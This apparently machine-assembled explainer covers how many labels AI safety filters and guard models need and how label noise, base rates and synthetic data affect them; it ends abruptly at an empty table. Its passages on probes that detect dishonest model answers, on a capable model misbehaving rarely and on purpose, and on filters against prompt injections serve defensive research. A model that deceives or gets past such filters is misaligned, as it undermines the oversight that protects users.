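# How few labels a safety filter needs, and what wrong labels do to it

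## What does a safety filter do, and what does it learn from its labels?

A safety filter is a classifier that decides whether a generative model's output, such as a chatbot's answer or a generated image, may reach the user. Developers add filters because a model's own training does not reliably stop it from producing outputs such as instructions for a weapon or a nude image that nobody requested. A filter that is itself a language model, further trained for this job, is usually called a guard model.

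A safety filter learns its rule from a large number of examples that people or other models have labelled safe or unsafe. A training procedure adjusts the classifier until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. Labels are expensive, and some of them are wrong. In *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation*, Dinută, Sîrbu and Rebedea (2025) attribute the errors partly to the subjectivity of the task and partly to developers handing the labelling over to AI models.

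### From a score to a decision

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how chemists got from snake venom to captopril, a blood-pressure drug, and the chatbot drafts an answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) recounts this history, in which scientists isolated the venom components that make human blood pressure crash. That detail makes the exchange awkward for a filter. The filter reads the question and the draft and estimates the probability that the exchange is unsafe, as a score between 0 and 1. The operator has set a threshold in advance. If the score is 0.3, the filter lets the answer through at a threshold of 0.5 but blocks it at a threshold of 0.2.

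*Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) writes the same arrangement in symbols. A language model produces the answer y to a prompt x with probability p(y|x). A guard model then assigns the pair a label s, where s = 1 means safe. The user receives y with probability p(s = 1|x, y) and a stock refusal with probability p(s = 0|x, y). With a threshold, the user instead receives y whenever p(s = 1|x, y) is high enough, and the refusal otherwise.

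When a safety filter blocks a request to one of Anthropic's Fable 5 models, the request usually goes to a less capable model instead of being refused, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The filters check every request, including files and search results as well as the user's own words, and can block it before the answer begins or partway through.

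Setting the threshold means choosing which errors to tolerate. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses two settings. One maximises the sum of the share of unsafe items caught and the share of safe items let through. The other is the lowest score of any known harmful example, so that the filter catches every such example. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set thresholds by refusal rate, so that the filter refused 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Their final system first screens every exchange with a probe, a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations and uses little compute. The probe passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. A false alarm at the probe uses some computing time but does not itself cause a refusal, so the probe's threshold can be low.

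### Rejecting, steering and cleaning

Everything so far concerns rejection, in which the filter judges what the model writes. Some filters judge an answer piece by piece as the model writes it. For example, the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard model that scores each token (a word or a fragment of one), so that the operator can cut the answer off before the harmful part is complete.

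Steering changes an output while the model is generating it. For example, a diffusion model generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing it over many small steps. In *Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback*, Yoon, Myoung and colleagues (2023) trained a small classifier r(x) to estimate the probability that image x is acceptable. At each step, they nudged the picture in the direction that raises the logarithm of r. If the model on its own produces images with probability p(x), the steered model produces them roughly in proportion to p(x) · r(x), so pictures with r near zero almost never appear. The user doesn't see a refusal, and errors in r shift what the model draws.

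Developers can also run the filter on the training text, before the model exists. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) aimed to keep text about biological threats out of a model's training data. It used a keyword list to pick out suspect documents, scored those with a fine-tuned classifier, and excluded any that scored above a threshold. The classifier used about 0.83% as much computation as training did. A mistake at this stage lasts longer than a bad refusal. *DETER* (2026) points out that the model can still learn from a document the classifier misses, and that a false alarm deletes useful text.

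### Who makes the labels, and what they record

A dataset often mixes several kinds of labeller. In *Deep Ignorance*, experts labelled the biothreat documents and the ordinary biology that resembles them, and a language model labelled general text. OpenAI's moderation filter relied on outside annotators. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe how staff auditors checked the annotators' work and regular meetings covered the cases where the two groups disagreed. They also note that crowdsourcing was then the most common way to label at scale, and that workers without expertise can lower the quality of the labels.

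Models have since taken on much of the labelling. For *DT-Guard* (2026), researchers gathered 1.9 million raw samples and had the language model GLM-5.1 annotate them, followed by rounds of voting and expert checks. The Qwen Team had several of its own models vote on labels and used a small set of human labels as the reference. Dinută and colleagues report on two datasets that many guard models learn from: WildGuard's training set is 85% GPT output, and people and a jury of language models labelled Aegis 2.0 together.

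A written policy can also be the starting point. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a "constitution" of plain-language rules that, for example, permit help with college chemistry homework and forbid help with making Schedule 1 chemicals. A model turns the rules into synthetic training examples. This takes little effort, but labels produced with little effort can do damage. Markov and colleagues asked a model for unsafe or safe texts and used the request as the label. When they added twice as many such examples as they already had, their filter got worse.

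Safety filters' labels vary in what they record. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, each label is a single yes or no for a whole exchange and doesn't mark which sentence was harmful. The probe still has to judge unfinished answers, so Cunningham and colleagues average its scores over consecutive tokens during training to keep one isolated high score from getting a text flagged. OpenAI's filter predicts eight categories, and one text can fall into several. Qwen3Guard's labels include a severity (safe, controversial or unsafe), a category and, for answers, whether the model refused. The *DT-Guard* labels add the user's intent and a written chain of reasoning.

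None of these labels measures harm directly, so a filter trained on them predicts how a labeller would mark an item. Yoon and colleagues, for example, define their target as the probability that an image carries the label "benign". A filter also learns features that happen to correlate with the labels, which can mislead it even when every label is correct. Markov and colleagues found that their model flagged the bare phrase "all immigrants" as hateful, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples that contained it were hateful. The Qwen Team guards against this with matched pairs, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the word "make" doesn't predict the label. The share of safe examples also affects what the model flags. When the team doubled it, the model began to pass some borderline items that it had previously classified as unsafe.

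### One million outputs

Suppose a filter handles one million outputs, and 0.1% of them are unsafe (the base rate). It catches 95% of the unsafe outputs and blocks 1% of the safe ones.

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Delivered | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The filter blocks 95% of unsafe items (its recall) and lets through the other 5% (its miss rate). It also blocks 1% of safe items (its false-block rate, which most papers call the false-positive rate). Its precision, the share of blocked items that are unsafe, is 950 out of 10,940, or 8.7%, so roughly eleven of every twelve items it blocks are safe.

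The filter's precision is low because safe outputs outnumber unsafe ones by 999 to 1, not because it has malfunctioned. Wrongly flagging even a small fraction of the safe outputs produces many false alarms. If 10% of outputs were unsafe, the same filter's precision would rise to 91%, which is why a test set with a high share of harmful examples makes any filter look better than it will in use. Real base rates can be even lower than the 0.1% assumed here. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of sampled user prompts and hateful threats in 0.017%. At those rates, a random batch of 10,000 prompts would contain about four examples of self-harm and two of hateful threats, so finding unsafe examples to label takes a lot of searching.

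The most effective fix is to lower the false-block rate. At 0.05%, with recall unchanged, wrong blocks fall from 9,990 to about 500 and precision rises to 66%. Such rates are achievable, since the final system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of production traffic in total. Some operators accept much higher rates. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it tuned the filters to be cautious, and its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that they triggered in under 5% of sessions.

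Plain accuracy is nearly useless at these base rates. The filter in the table is right 99.0% of the time, and a filter that blocked nothing at all would be right 99.9% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It measures agreement between two labellers beyond what chance would produce, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none beyond chance. Treat the filter as one labeller and a faultless expert as the other. They agree on 98.996% of items, but two labellers who scattered their marks at random, at the same overall rates, would agree on 98.808%. Kappa is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain:

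(0.98996 − 0.98808) / (1 − 0.98808) ≈ 0.16

Markov and colleagues had the same problem when they audited their annotators. The annotators' raw agreement with the auditors could look very good simply because nearly every item was safe. They switched to auditing ten items labeled unsafe and ten items the model scored above 50% in each category.

AUROC, another common measure, is the chance that a random unsafe item scores higher than a random safe one. It does not depend on the threshold. The table does not determine it exactly, but any filter with those two error rates must have an AUROC between 0.94 and 0.9995. AUROC also does not depend on the base rate, so a filter can rank items almost perfectly even when most of the items it blocks are safe. Papers also report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which depends on the threshold and is 0.16 here.

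A filter can also score well overall but badly on one kind of prompt. In the comparison in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the guard model WildGuard comes within a tenth of a point of the best overall F1, but it wrongly flags 23% of harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as how to kill a mosquito.

(Conventions differ between papers. Here a positive is an unsafe example. The Qwen Team calls safe examples positive, and what Yoon and colleagues call precision is the share of generated images that are acceptable.)

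### Wrong labels and contested ones

Label noise means labels that differ from those a careful expert would give when applying the policy. Researchers sort it into types by what the chance of an error depends on.

With symmetric noise, every label is equally likely to be wrong, whatever the item contains. If a software fault swapped the labels on a random 1% of the million outputs above, cake recipes and bomb recipes alike, 990 unsafe items would still be labeled unsafe, but so would 9,990 safe ones. Most items labeled unsafe would therefore be safe, for the same reason that the filter's precision was low.

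With class-dependent noise, unsafe items are mislabeled as safe at one rate, a, and safe items are mislabeled as unsafe at another, b. Hurried workers who press "safe" unless an item is obviously unsafe might mislabel 20% of the unsafe items (a = 20%) but only 0.1% of the safe ones (b = 0.1%).

Example-dependent noise lets both rates vary with the item. Annotators rarely mislabel a cake recipe, but they are more likely to mislabel the captopril question, particularly if they don't know pharmacology. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires the two rates to sum to less than 1 for every item. If annotators marked 60% of the innocent venom questions unsafe and 50% of the dangerous lookalikes safe, the rates would sum to 1.1. An innocent question would then be more likely to be marked unsafe than a dangerous one, and more labels from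 the same people would only reinforce the error. Example-dependent noise is the most realistic kind, but for a long time it was the least studied. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, found that most methods assumed noise didn't depend on the item. The simpler models treat all items of a class as equally easy to mislabel, as *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) explains.

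All three definitions assume there is a right answer, and sometimes there isn't one. Markov and colleagues cite a 2016 study of hate speech in which feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowd workers. Neither side's labels can be called noisy until someone has decided what counts as hate speech. Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" grade for such items, and the operator chooses whether to treat them as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The largest version has a higher F1 in loose mode on OpenAI's moderation test set (81.3, against 68.8 in strict mode), but a higher F1 in strict mode on the original Aegis set (91.4, against 76.0 in loose mode). Much of the apparent error on either test is probably a difference in policy between the people who labelled it and the people who built the filter.

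The correct label for a request can also change when the policy changes. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules, produced new training data from them and retrained it. In testing, the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%. A question about a lab result that was correctly labelled as blocked in June now had to be labelled as allowed, though no labeller had made a mistake. The definition of "false positive" varies too. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, the safety document that accompanies the model, uses the term only for blocked requests that the classifier is not meant to block, which excludes benign uses blocked on purpose as a safety margin. The August announcement also applies it to low-risk requests inside that margin. A false-block rate is therefore hard to interpret without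 knowing which definition it uses.

The number of labels used in practice spans four orders of magnitude. Yoon and colleagues steered an image model with about 100 human labels, while the Qwen Team trained its guard model on 1.19 million samples. How much wrong labels affect what people receive depends on where a filter falls in that range. If a filter is trained on only ten unsafe examples, one wrong label among them is a tenth of its evidence about harm. Among a million labels, a single error has almost no effect, and the errors to worry about are the ones labellers make repeatedly on the same kind of example.

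## How well do filters trained on tens or hundreds of labels work?

The claim that a few minutes of labelling can be enough comes from steering experiments by Yoon and colleagues. In each of five tasks, they labelled a small sample of a diffusion model's images and trained the steering classifier to recognise one unwanted feature, such as a stock-photo watermark on a picture of a church. The table gives the results for the best version of the method.

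| What they wanted to remove | Unwanted images in training | Labelling time | Unwanted share before | Unwanted share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten sevens with a crossbar | 10 | under 2 minutes | 11.9% | 0.42% |
| Watermarks on churches | 30 | about 3 minutes | 11.4% | 0.76% |
| Human faces in pictures of a fish, the tench | 30, in three rounds | at most 3 minutes | 68.6% | 1.0% |
| "Broken" bedrooms | 100 | about 15 minutes | 12.6% | 1.36% |
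| Stray text in pictures of people | 100 | at most 5 minutes | 23.7% | 1.24% |

The labelling times cover only the training labels, and measuring the results took thousands more labels. The labellers spent much of their time finding unwanted images. They went through about 100 images to collect 10 crossed sevens, and about 900 to collect 100 broken bedroom images.

### Getting more out of ten bad images

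Training the classifier, which Yoon and colleagues call a reward model, minimises

−α · y · log r − (1 − y) · log(1 − r)

where r is the classifier's score for an image, and y is 1 if the image is acceptable and 0 if it is unwanted. With α = 1, both kinds of mistake would cost the same. Yoon and colleagues set α to 0.1 for the watermarks, faces and bedrooms and to 0.02 for the digits, so a mistake on an unwanted image weighed ten or fifty times as much as one on an acceptable image.

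In the four of five tasks where acceptable images were the majority, Yoon and colleagues trained five classifiers instead of one and multiplied their scores. They trained each classifier on all the unwanted images and an equal number of acceptable ones drawn at random. Five scores of 0.9 give a product of 0.59, but four scores of 0.9 and one of 0.05 give 0.03. One low score is therefore enough to make the product low, even if only one classifier has learned to recognise the unwanted feature.

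The tench pictures needed a different approach because most of them showed an angler posing with the catch. Yoon and colleagues labelled ten images with faces and ten without, trained a classifier, and used it to steer the generation of new images. They labelled ten more of each kind from the new images, retrained on all the labels so far, and repeated this once more. The new examples with faces were the ones the previous classifier had failed to prevent. The share of images with faces fell to 17.8% after the first round, 7.5% after the second and 2.2% after the third. When they instead collected all 60 labels in a single round, 6.8% of the images still had faces.

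Repeated rounds take little work only while bad images are common. Yoon and colleagues estimate that once steering has made watermarks rare, finding ten more could require looking through about 1,000 images.

Some of the improvement came from extra computation rather than labels. In the best versions, the generator repeated each denoising step several times, adding noise back in between, and in some tasks it also adjusted its prediction of the finished image to raise r. With the same labels, the extra computation cut the share of broken bedrooms from 4.56% to 1.36%. It also accounts for the last drop in the tench task, from 2.2% to 1.0%.

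### The same classifiers as ordinary filters

Yoon and colleagues also tried plain rejection, generating images without steering and discarding those that scored below a threshold. They used the tench classifier from the first round, trained on 20 labels. At a threshold of 0.5, it accepted 28.2% of the images, and 32.0% of those had faces. When they used the same classifier for steering instead, 17.8% of the images had faces.

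Of 1,000 unsteered images, about 686 have faces and 314 don't. The classifier accepts 282, of which about 90 have faces, so its miss rate as a filter is 13% (90 of 686). It also blocks about 122 of the 314 acceptable images, a false-block rate of 39%. For the bedroom classifiers, which had 100 bad examples to learn from, the same arithmetic gives a miss rate of 25% and a false-block rate of 18% at a threshold of 0.5, or 10% and 38% at 0.8. Even the lowest of these false-block rates, 18%, would be too high for a chatbot operator to use.

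The weighted training is part of the reason, because it lowers scores and makes the filter more likely to block images. A lower threshold would block fewer acceptable images but let more bad ones through.

For the bedroom images, steering had a clear advantage over rejection only with the extra computation. Steering with the five classifiers alone left 4.56% of the images broken, while rejection left 4.16% or 2.30%, depending on the threshold. The comparison isn't exact, because the rejection test averaged the five scores instead of multiplying them. Steering spares the user a refusal, but its mistakes may reduce variety if the classifier pushes the generator away from acceptable images that resemble bad ones. Yoon and colleagues checked variety only by looking at samples.

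The targets were also unusually clear-cut. None was harmful content, and nobody was trying to get past the classifier. The authors labelled everything themselves and wrote down seven criteria and three exceptions for even the vaguest target. For example, a distorted bed makes a bedroom "broken", but garbled text on the wall does not. Labels from a crowd of annotators applying a hate-speech policy would be much less consistent.

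### Many safe examples and a handful of unsafe ones

A developer watching for a rare kind of misbehaviour has the same imbalance in a more extreme form, with thousands of ordinary outputs and perhaps three bad ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested how well probes work with this imbalance. Most of their probes combine a model's internal activations over a whole text into one list of numbers and learn a weight for each number.

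Tyagi and Heimersheim tested probes on two tasks. One was to find spam among emails from the company Enron, using the activations of the language model Gemma-2-9b. The other was to detect dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B on MASK, a benchmark in which a model first gets a neutral question and then a prompt that pressures it to give a different answer. They trained each probe once with equal numbers of positives and negatives, and once with all the negatives they had (1,750 ordinary emails or 340 honest answers). For most probe types, they weighted the examples so that the few positives counted as much in total as the many negatives.

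The table shows how much the extra negatives changed the results, on average, for the five best probe designs. Recall is measured at a false-block rate of 1%.

| Test | Positives in training | Change in AUROC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron spam | 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 points |
| Enron spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| MASK honesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +3.4 points |
| MASK honesty | 50–150 | +0.007 | +4.1 points |
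| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 1–10 | +0.012 | −3.1 points |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 50–150 | −0.011 | −5.9 points |

Extra negatives improved the ranking mainly when positives were very scarce. They didn't reliably help with a new kind of message, and recall fell on text messages, which the probes had never seen in training. One plausible reason is that a probe trained on 1,750 ordinary Enron emails learns a lot about Enron emails but little about text messages.

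Yoon and colleagues' results seem at first to contradict this. For comparison, they trained one single classifier on a balanced set and another on the same unwanted images plus about five times as many acceptable ones. The table gives the share of images that were still unwanted after steering.

| Task | One classifier, balanced | One classifier, all acceptable images | Five balanced classifiers |
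|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed sevens | 1.30% | 0.98% | 0.60% |
| Watermarks | 3.02% | 3.84% | 1.36% |
| Broken bedrooms | 8.68% | 8.48% | 4.56% |
| Stray text | 7.10% | 7.95% | 3.86% |

The balanced classifier did better than the one trained on all the acceptable images on two tasks and worse on two, so the extra images didn't consistently help or hurt a single classifier. The five classifiers together also used all the acceptable images, in balanced portions, and they beat both single classifiers on every task. Extra safe examples can therefore help in both settings, provided the training method keeps them from outweighing the unsafe ones. Weighting was not always enough to do this. Yoon and colleagues lowered α further for the classifier trained on all the acceptable images, and it still did worse on watermarks and text.

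The training method may also matter. A typical probe learns only the weights it applies to fixed activations. For the photographs, Yoon and colleagues retrained every layer of an 18-layer network on as few as 60 images, which lets the network fit chance patterns in the sample far more easily.

### Letting a model make the missing examples

If unsafe examples are scarce, a language model can write more. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave GPT-4o-mini between one and ten real spam emails and asked it for new ones. Doubling the number of spam examples this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 10.4 points, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. At ten or twenty times the original number, performance generally got worse, especially when there were very few real emails. Some of the generated emails were near-copies of one another, and the probes had probably begun to learn GPT-4o-mini's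 style.

The two authors doubt that the trick would work in the case they care most about, a highly capable model that misbehaves rarely and on purpose. The misbehaving model might be the only system able to write realistic new examples, and people could not easily check what it wrote.

A model can also turn unsafe examples into safe ones. In *SAFETYPAIRS*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) took images that broke a written policy and had an editing model remove only the offending detail, such as a weapon or blood. Each edited image was safe but otherwise nearly identical to the original. The researchers then trained small classifiers on the output of existing image-recognition networks, using 2 to 32 images per class. Adding the edited images to the training data improved both F1 and AUROC on images the classifiers had not seen.

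When Helbling and colleagues made the twins for their full dataset, 72% of the edits failed an automatic check, and they rejected 23% of the remainder by hand. The method also needs a written reason why each original is unsafe, which gives the editing model much more information than a yes-or-no label would.

### Guard models

Guard models are much larger than these classifiers and usually have to cover many kinds of harm. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) measured how a guard model improves with more data by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose chat model, to write out its reasoning before deciding whether a prompt or an answer was harmful. The training examples came from WildGuard's dataset. The smaller training sets were random samples, and the scores for them are averages over four samples of each size.

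| Training examples | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.774 |
| 500 | 0.746 |
| 1,000 | 0.780 |
| 2,500 | 0.828 |
| 5,000 | 0.840 |
| Full dataset | 0.841 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the first 5,000 examples. With 500, the model did slightly worse than with no safety training.

Much of the gap between models trained on 500 and 5,000 examples comes from the amount of training rather than the number of labels. Sreedhar and colleagues' standard recipe goes through the data five times, so a model with 500 examples gets a tenth as much training as one with 5,000. In a separate run, they went through 500 examples 50 times, for a total of 25,000 presentations, the same as five passes over 5,000. That model reached 0.828, which closed most of the gap without any new labels.

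Each of the 500 examples also came with more than a label. It included an explanation, on average 15 sentences long, from DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that had seen the correct answer. It is less clear that the explanations are the reason so little data was needed. Sreedhar and colleagues trained only reasoning models on the smaller samples, so they could not compare them with label-only models trained on the same amount of data. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) describes a guard without reasoning that came within 0.6 F1 points of a reasoning guard on a quarter of the data.

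Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2025) found an even flatter curve in *PSRT*. To save the time a reasoning guard spends writing its explanation, they replaced the explanation with about 250 artificial tokens. They learned the tokens' values from labelled prompts and left the guard itself unchanged. Going from 2,500 training examples to 40,000 made no significant difference on four benchmarks. But the guards had already been through full safety training, so the small dataset only had to teach them a shortcut to judgements they could already make. This doesn't show that 2,500 labels would be enough to build such a guard from a general-purpose model.

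### Filters built from a written policy

Some developers skip most of the labelling and start from a description of what the filter should block. The simplest way is to put this policy in a prompt and ask a general-purpose model to apply it. Helbling and colleagues tested this on eight models that can read images, and none exceeded 76% accuracy, although the policy contained all the information needed to classify the images. GPT-4o caught only 46% of the unsafe images in an existing test set and 39% in the set with edited twins. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do considerably better.

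Adding a few labelled cases to the prompt can help. In *Case as Judge* (2026), a model caught 49% of sexual images without examples and 71% with a fixed set of them. A model fine-tuned for the task caught 83%. The best method in the comparison caught 92% by looking up similar past cases and taking a vote of their labels. It needs no retraining when the policy changes, but someone still has to label the library of past cases.

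The choice of examples matters too. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested prompts containing ten safe posts and, for each label, ten past decisions from the moderation service of the social network Bluesky. On a random selection of posts, the most typical examples of each violation worked better than the alternatives. The GPT model in that test flagged 0.93% of safe posts, and the other models flagged none.

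Alternatively, a large model can use the policy to write training examples for a small filter, which takes less compute to run. Simply asking for unsafe texts is risky, as Markov and colleagues found when synthetic examples made their filter worse. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) suggests this happens because a model asked for "unsafe" examples relies on what it learned in training about what is unsafe, whatever the policy says. Many of the resulting examples are harmless, and a model trained on them learns to refuse too much.

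Two projects from 2026 tried to fix this with more elaborate generation. *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) starts with a rule and a few unlabelled examples. It picks a label at random and has a model write a borderline case that fits it. A second model generates an argument for the label, and a panel of other models judges the case. The case enters the training set only if every judge agrees with the label; otherwise the first model revises it. One rule concerned customers who repeat the same message three times. The system wrote a conversation in which a customer asks whether adding selections to a bet increases the payout, then whether it decreases it. One judge model flagged these as rephrasings of one question, and the system revised the conversation until the questions were clearly different. This procedure produces cleaner labels, but it also removes some of the cases on which reasonable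 people would disagree.

Mazza and Levi tested their filters on 112 to 200 human-curated cases per rule. The small model in the table is GPT-4.1-nano, and the figures are accuracies.

| Rule | Small model, prompt only | GPT-5-mini, prompt only | GPT-4.1, prompt only | Small model after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond correctly to repeated messages | 52% | 94% | 90% | 96% |
| Never reveal employees' GPS locations | 70% | 87% | 82% | 87% |
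| Follow the instructions for a research plan | 52% | 92% | 80% | 93% |
| Comply with health-advice rules | 80% | 73% | 85% | 89% |

Before training, the model was close to guessing on two of the rules; afterwards it matched much larger models but did not clearly surpass them. With 112 test cases, an accuracy of 87% has a standard error of about three points, so a lead of one or two points could easily be chance. Each filter enforces a single narrow rule. Both authors work at Plurai, a vendor.

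Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *Fence*, built two filters for internal tools at JPMorgan Chase and tested them on real queries labelled by people. For each filter, they collected a few hundred harmless queries from the tool's logs and had a model write an equal number of violations. A second model guessed which of two queries was real and which was synthetic, and explained its guess. A third used those explanations to improve the instructions for writing violations, which made the synthetic queries harder to tell from real ones.

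The first filter blocks prompt injections, queries that try to make a model ignore its instructions. Trained on 500 real and 500 synthetic queries, it reached a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for unsafe and safe items) of 0.92. A prompted GPT-5.2 reached 0.73. When Lakara and colleagues generated the violations in one pass, without the guessing game, their filter scored 0.86.

The second filter, which blocks off-topic queries, did much worse. It learned from 250 real and 250 synthetic queries, and its macro F1 was 0.66. The test contained 154 on-topic and 46 off-topic queries, so a filter that blocked nothing would be right 77% of the time, compared with 76% for the trained filter. The trained filter's accuracy and macro F1 together imply that it caught roughly half of the off-topic queries and wrongly blocked about one in six on-topic ones.

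The training data may explain part of the difficulty. All the harmless examples were real and all the violations were synthetic, so the filter could do well in training by learning to recognise machine-written text. The topic boundary is also specific to one product, whereas prompt injections look much the same across products and the base model has probably seen many of them.

### What the pretrained model supplies

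Nearly all of these filters begin with a model that had learned a great deal before anyone labelled an unsafe example. For the watermarks, bedrooms and stray text, Yoon and colleagues started from a network that could already classify ordinary photographs, and they found this essential for the harder tasks. The labels then mainly have to indicate which of the features that the network already detects are unwanted. (The classifiers for digits and fish are exceptions. They started from random weights, but each had to deal with only one narrow kind of picture.)

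Tyagi and Heimersheim's results fit this explanation. They repeated the spam task on Qwen models of increasing size, and probes on the larger models generally needed fewer positives, though not at every step. To test the probe and not the model's knowledge, they removed the emails that the underlying model misjudged when asked directly, so their results apply only to cases the model can already recognise. Spam is an easy concept for a modern language model, as they point out, but a new and subtle form of misbehaviour might not be.

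A probe can rank items well and still be a poor filter when the concept is fuzzier and the traffic is unfamiliar. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, 2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the training examples. On six outside datasets, most from real use, the average AUROC was above 0.91. But at a false-block rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations, and the best language model in the comparison caught 55%. If 0.1% of a million conversations were high-stakes, the probe would flag 430 of them along with 9,990 harmless ones.

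GPT-4o also labelled the test data, and McKenzie and colleagues discarded the conversations it rated ambiguous or labelled with low confidence, which made the test easier than real traffic in that respect. They checked a sample by hand and mostly agreed with its labels. Even so, individual words could cause the probe to make mistakes. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit, but not when they removed the word "emergency".

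Adding 32 labelled conversations from the setting where the probe would be used improved its AUROC considerably, and with more of them it outperformed a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The synthetic examples remained useful even with 256 real ones. McKenzie and colleagues still don't recommend letting such a probe block anything by itself. They suggest using it as a first stage before a larger model, much as Cunningham and colleagues do.

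## What sets the number of labels in theory?

Learning theory helps explain why a few labels are sometimes enough, and what makes the number grow. Much of it uses probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A learner sees random labelled examples and picks a rule for classifying new ones from the same source. The rule should be wrong on at most a share ε of new examples. An unlucky sample can mislead any learner, so the framework allows a small probability δ of missing this target.

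### Ruling out bad rules

Suppose a developer has a finite list H of candidate rules, one of which is perfect, and all the labels are correct. The developer labels n random items and picks any rule that agrees with every label.

Call a rule bad if its error rate is above ε. A bad rule agrees with one random label with probability below 1 − ε, so it agrees with all n labels with probability below (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). The list contains at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them agrees with every label is at most |H| · e^(−εn). To keep this below δ, the developer needs

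n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For a million rules, 1% error and 95% confidence, the formula gives (13.8 + 3.0) / 0.01, or about 1,700 labels. A billion rules would need only about 2,400, because the number of labels grows with the logarithm of the number of rules. Halving the permitted error, by contrast, doubles the number of labels.

*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) restates the bound in terms of description length. The number of labels is proportional to the length of the description needed to pick out one rule. A neural network with a million 16-bit weights takes 16 million bits to describe, so at 1% error the formula gives about 1.1 billion labels. Developers train much larger networks on far fewer labels, which suggests that the bound can greatly overestimate how many are needed.

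The bound is optimistic in another respect, because it ignores the computation needed to find a rule that fits. Valiant pointed out in 1984 that, for some functions from cryptography, a modest number of labels contains enough information to learn the function, but no feasible computation can extract it.

### Linear classifiers and good features

A typical probe is a linear classifier. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. There are infinitely many possible weights, so ln|H| is infinite and the formula no longer gives a finite number. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d, replaces ln|H|. It is the size of the largest set of items that the classifier could label in every possible way. For example, a straight line can divide three points on a sheet of paper in all eight ways, provided they aren't in a row, but it can't divide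 any four points in all sixteen ways, so its VC dimension is 3. A linear classifier with k features has a VC dimension of k + 1.

Hanneke proved in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015) that the best possible learner needs a number of labels proportional to (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε. For a probe that reads 4,000 activations, that is about 400,000 labels at 1% error, times some constant. Yet Tyagi and Heimersheim's probes learned to recognise spam from a handful of positive examples.

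The gap arises because the bound has to hold for any traffic. To prove that no learner can do better, *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) uses a very artificial case. With 4,000 features and 1% error, a single item makes up 96% of the traffic. Another 4,000 items share the remaining 4% equally, and knowing the label of one doesn't help predict the label of another. A learner can only guess the labels of the rare items it hasn't seen, and it gets half of those wrong. To bring the overall error down to 1%, it must see about half of the rare items, which takes roughly 69,000 random labels.

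Real traffic has more structure. Requests for bomb recipes resemble one another, and a good pretrained model gives them similar activations. One way to measure how much this helps is the margin γ, the distance between the classifier's boundary and the nearest item when every item's list of features is scaled to length 1. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise* (2023) states that, with clean labels, the number needed is proportional to 1/(γ²ε), however many features there are. At 1% error, features that raise the margin from 0.1 to 0.5 therefore cut the number of labels by a factor of 25, from 10,000 to 400 (again times a constant).

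This explains the direction of the effect better than its size, because a single venom question right next to the boundary makes γ tiny even if every other item is easy.

### The price of random errors

Now suppose the labels have symmetric noise, so each one is wrong with the same probability η. Even a perfect rule will disagree with some labels, so the developer picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest.

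A rule with true error e disagrees with a label in two cases: the rule is wrong and the label is right, or the rule is right and the label is wrong. The probability of disagreement is

e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η = η + e(1 − 2η)

Better rules still disagree with the noisy labels less often, so the noise doesn't change which rule is best, but it makes rules harder to tell apart. With clean labels, a perfect rule and one with 1% error disagree with 0% and 1% of the labels. With 10% noise, they disagree with 10% and 10.8%. A noise rate of η multiplies the gap by 1 − 2η, which here shrinks it from 1 point to 0.8. Random error in an estimate falls with the square root of the sample size, so detecting the smaller gap takes 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many labels.

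| Wrong labels | Share of the gap that remains | Factor on the number of labels |
|---|---|---|
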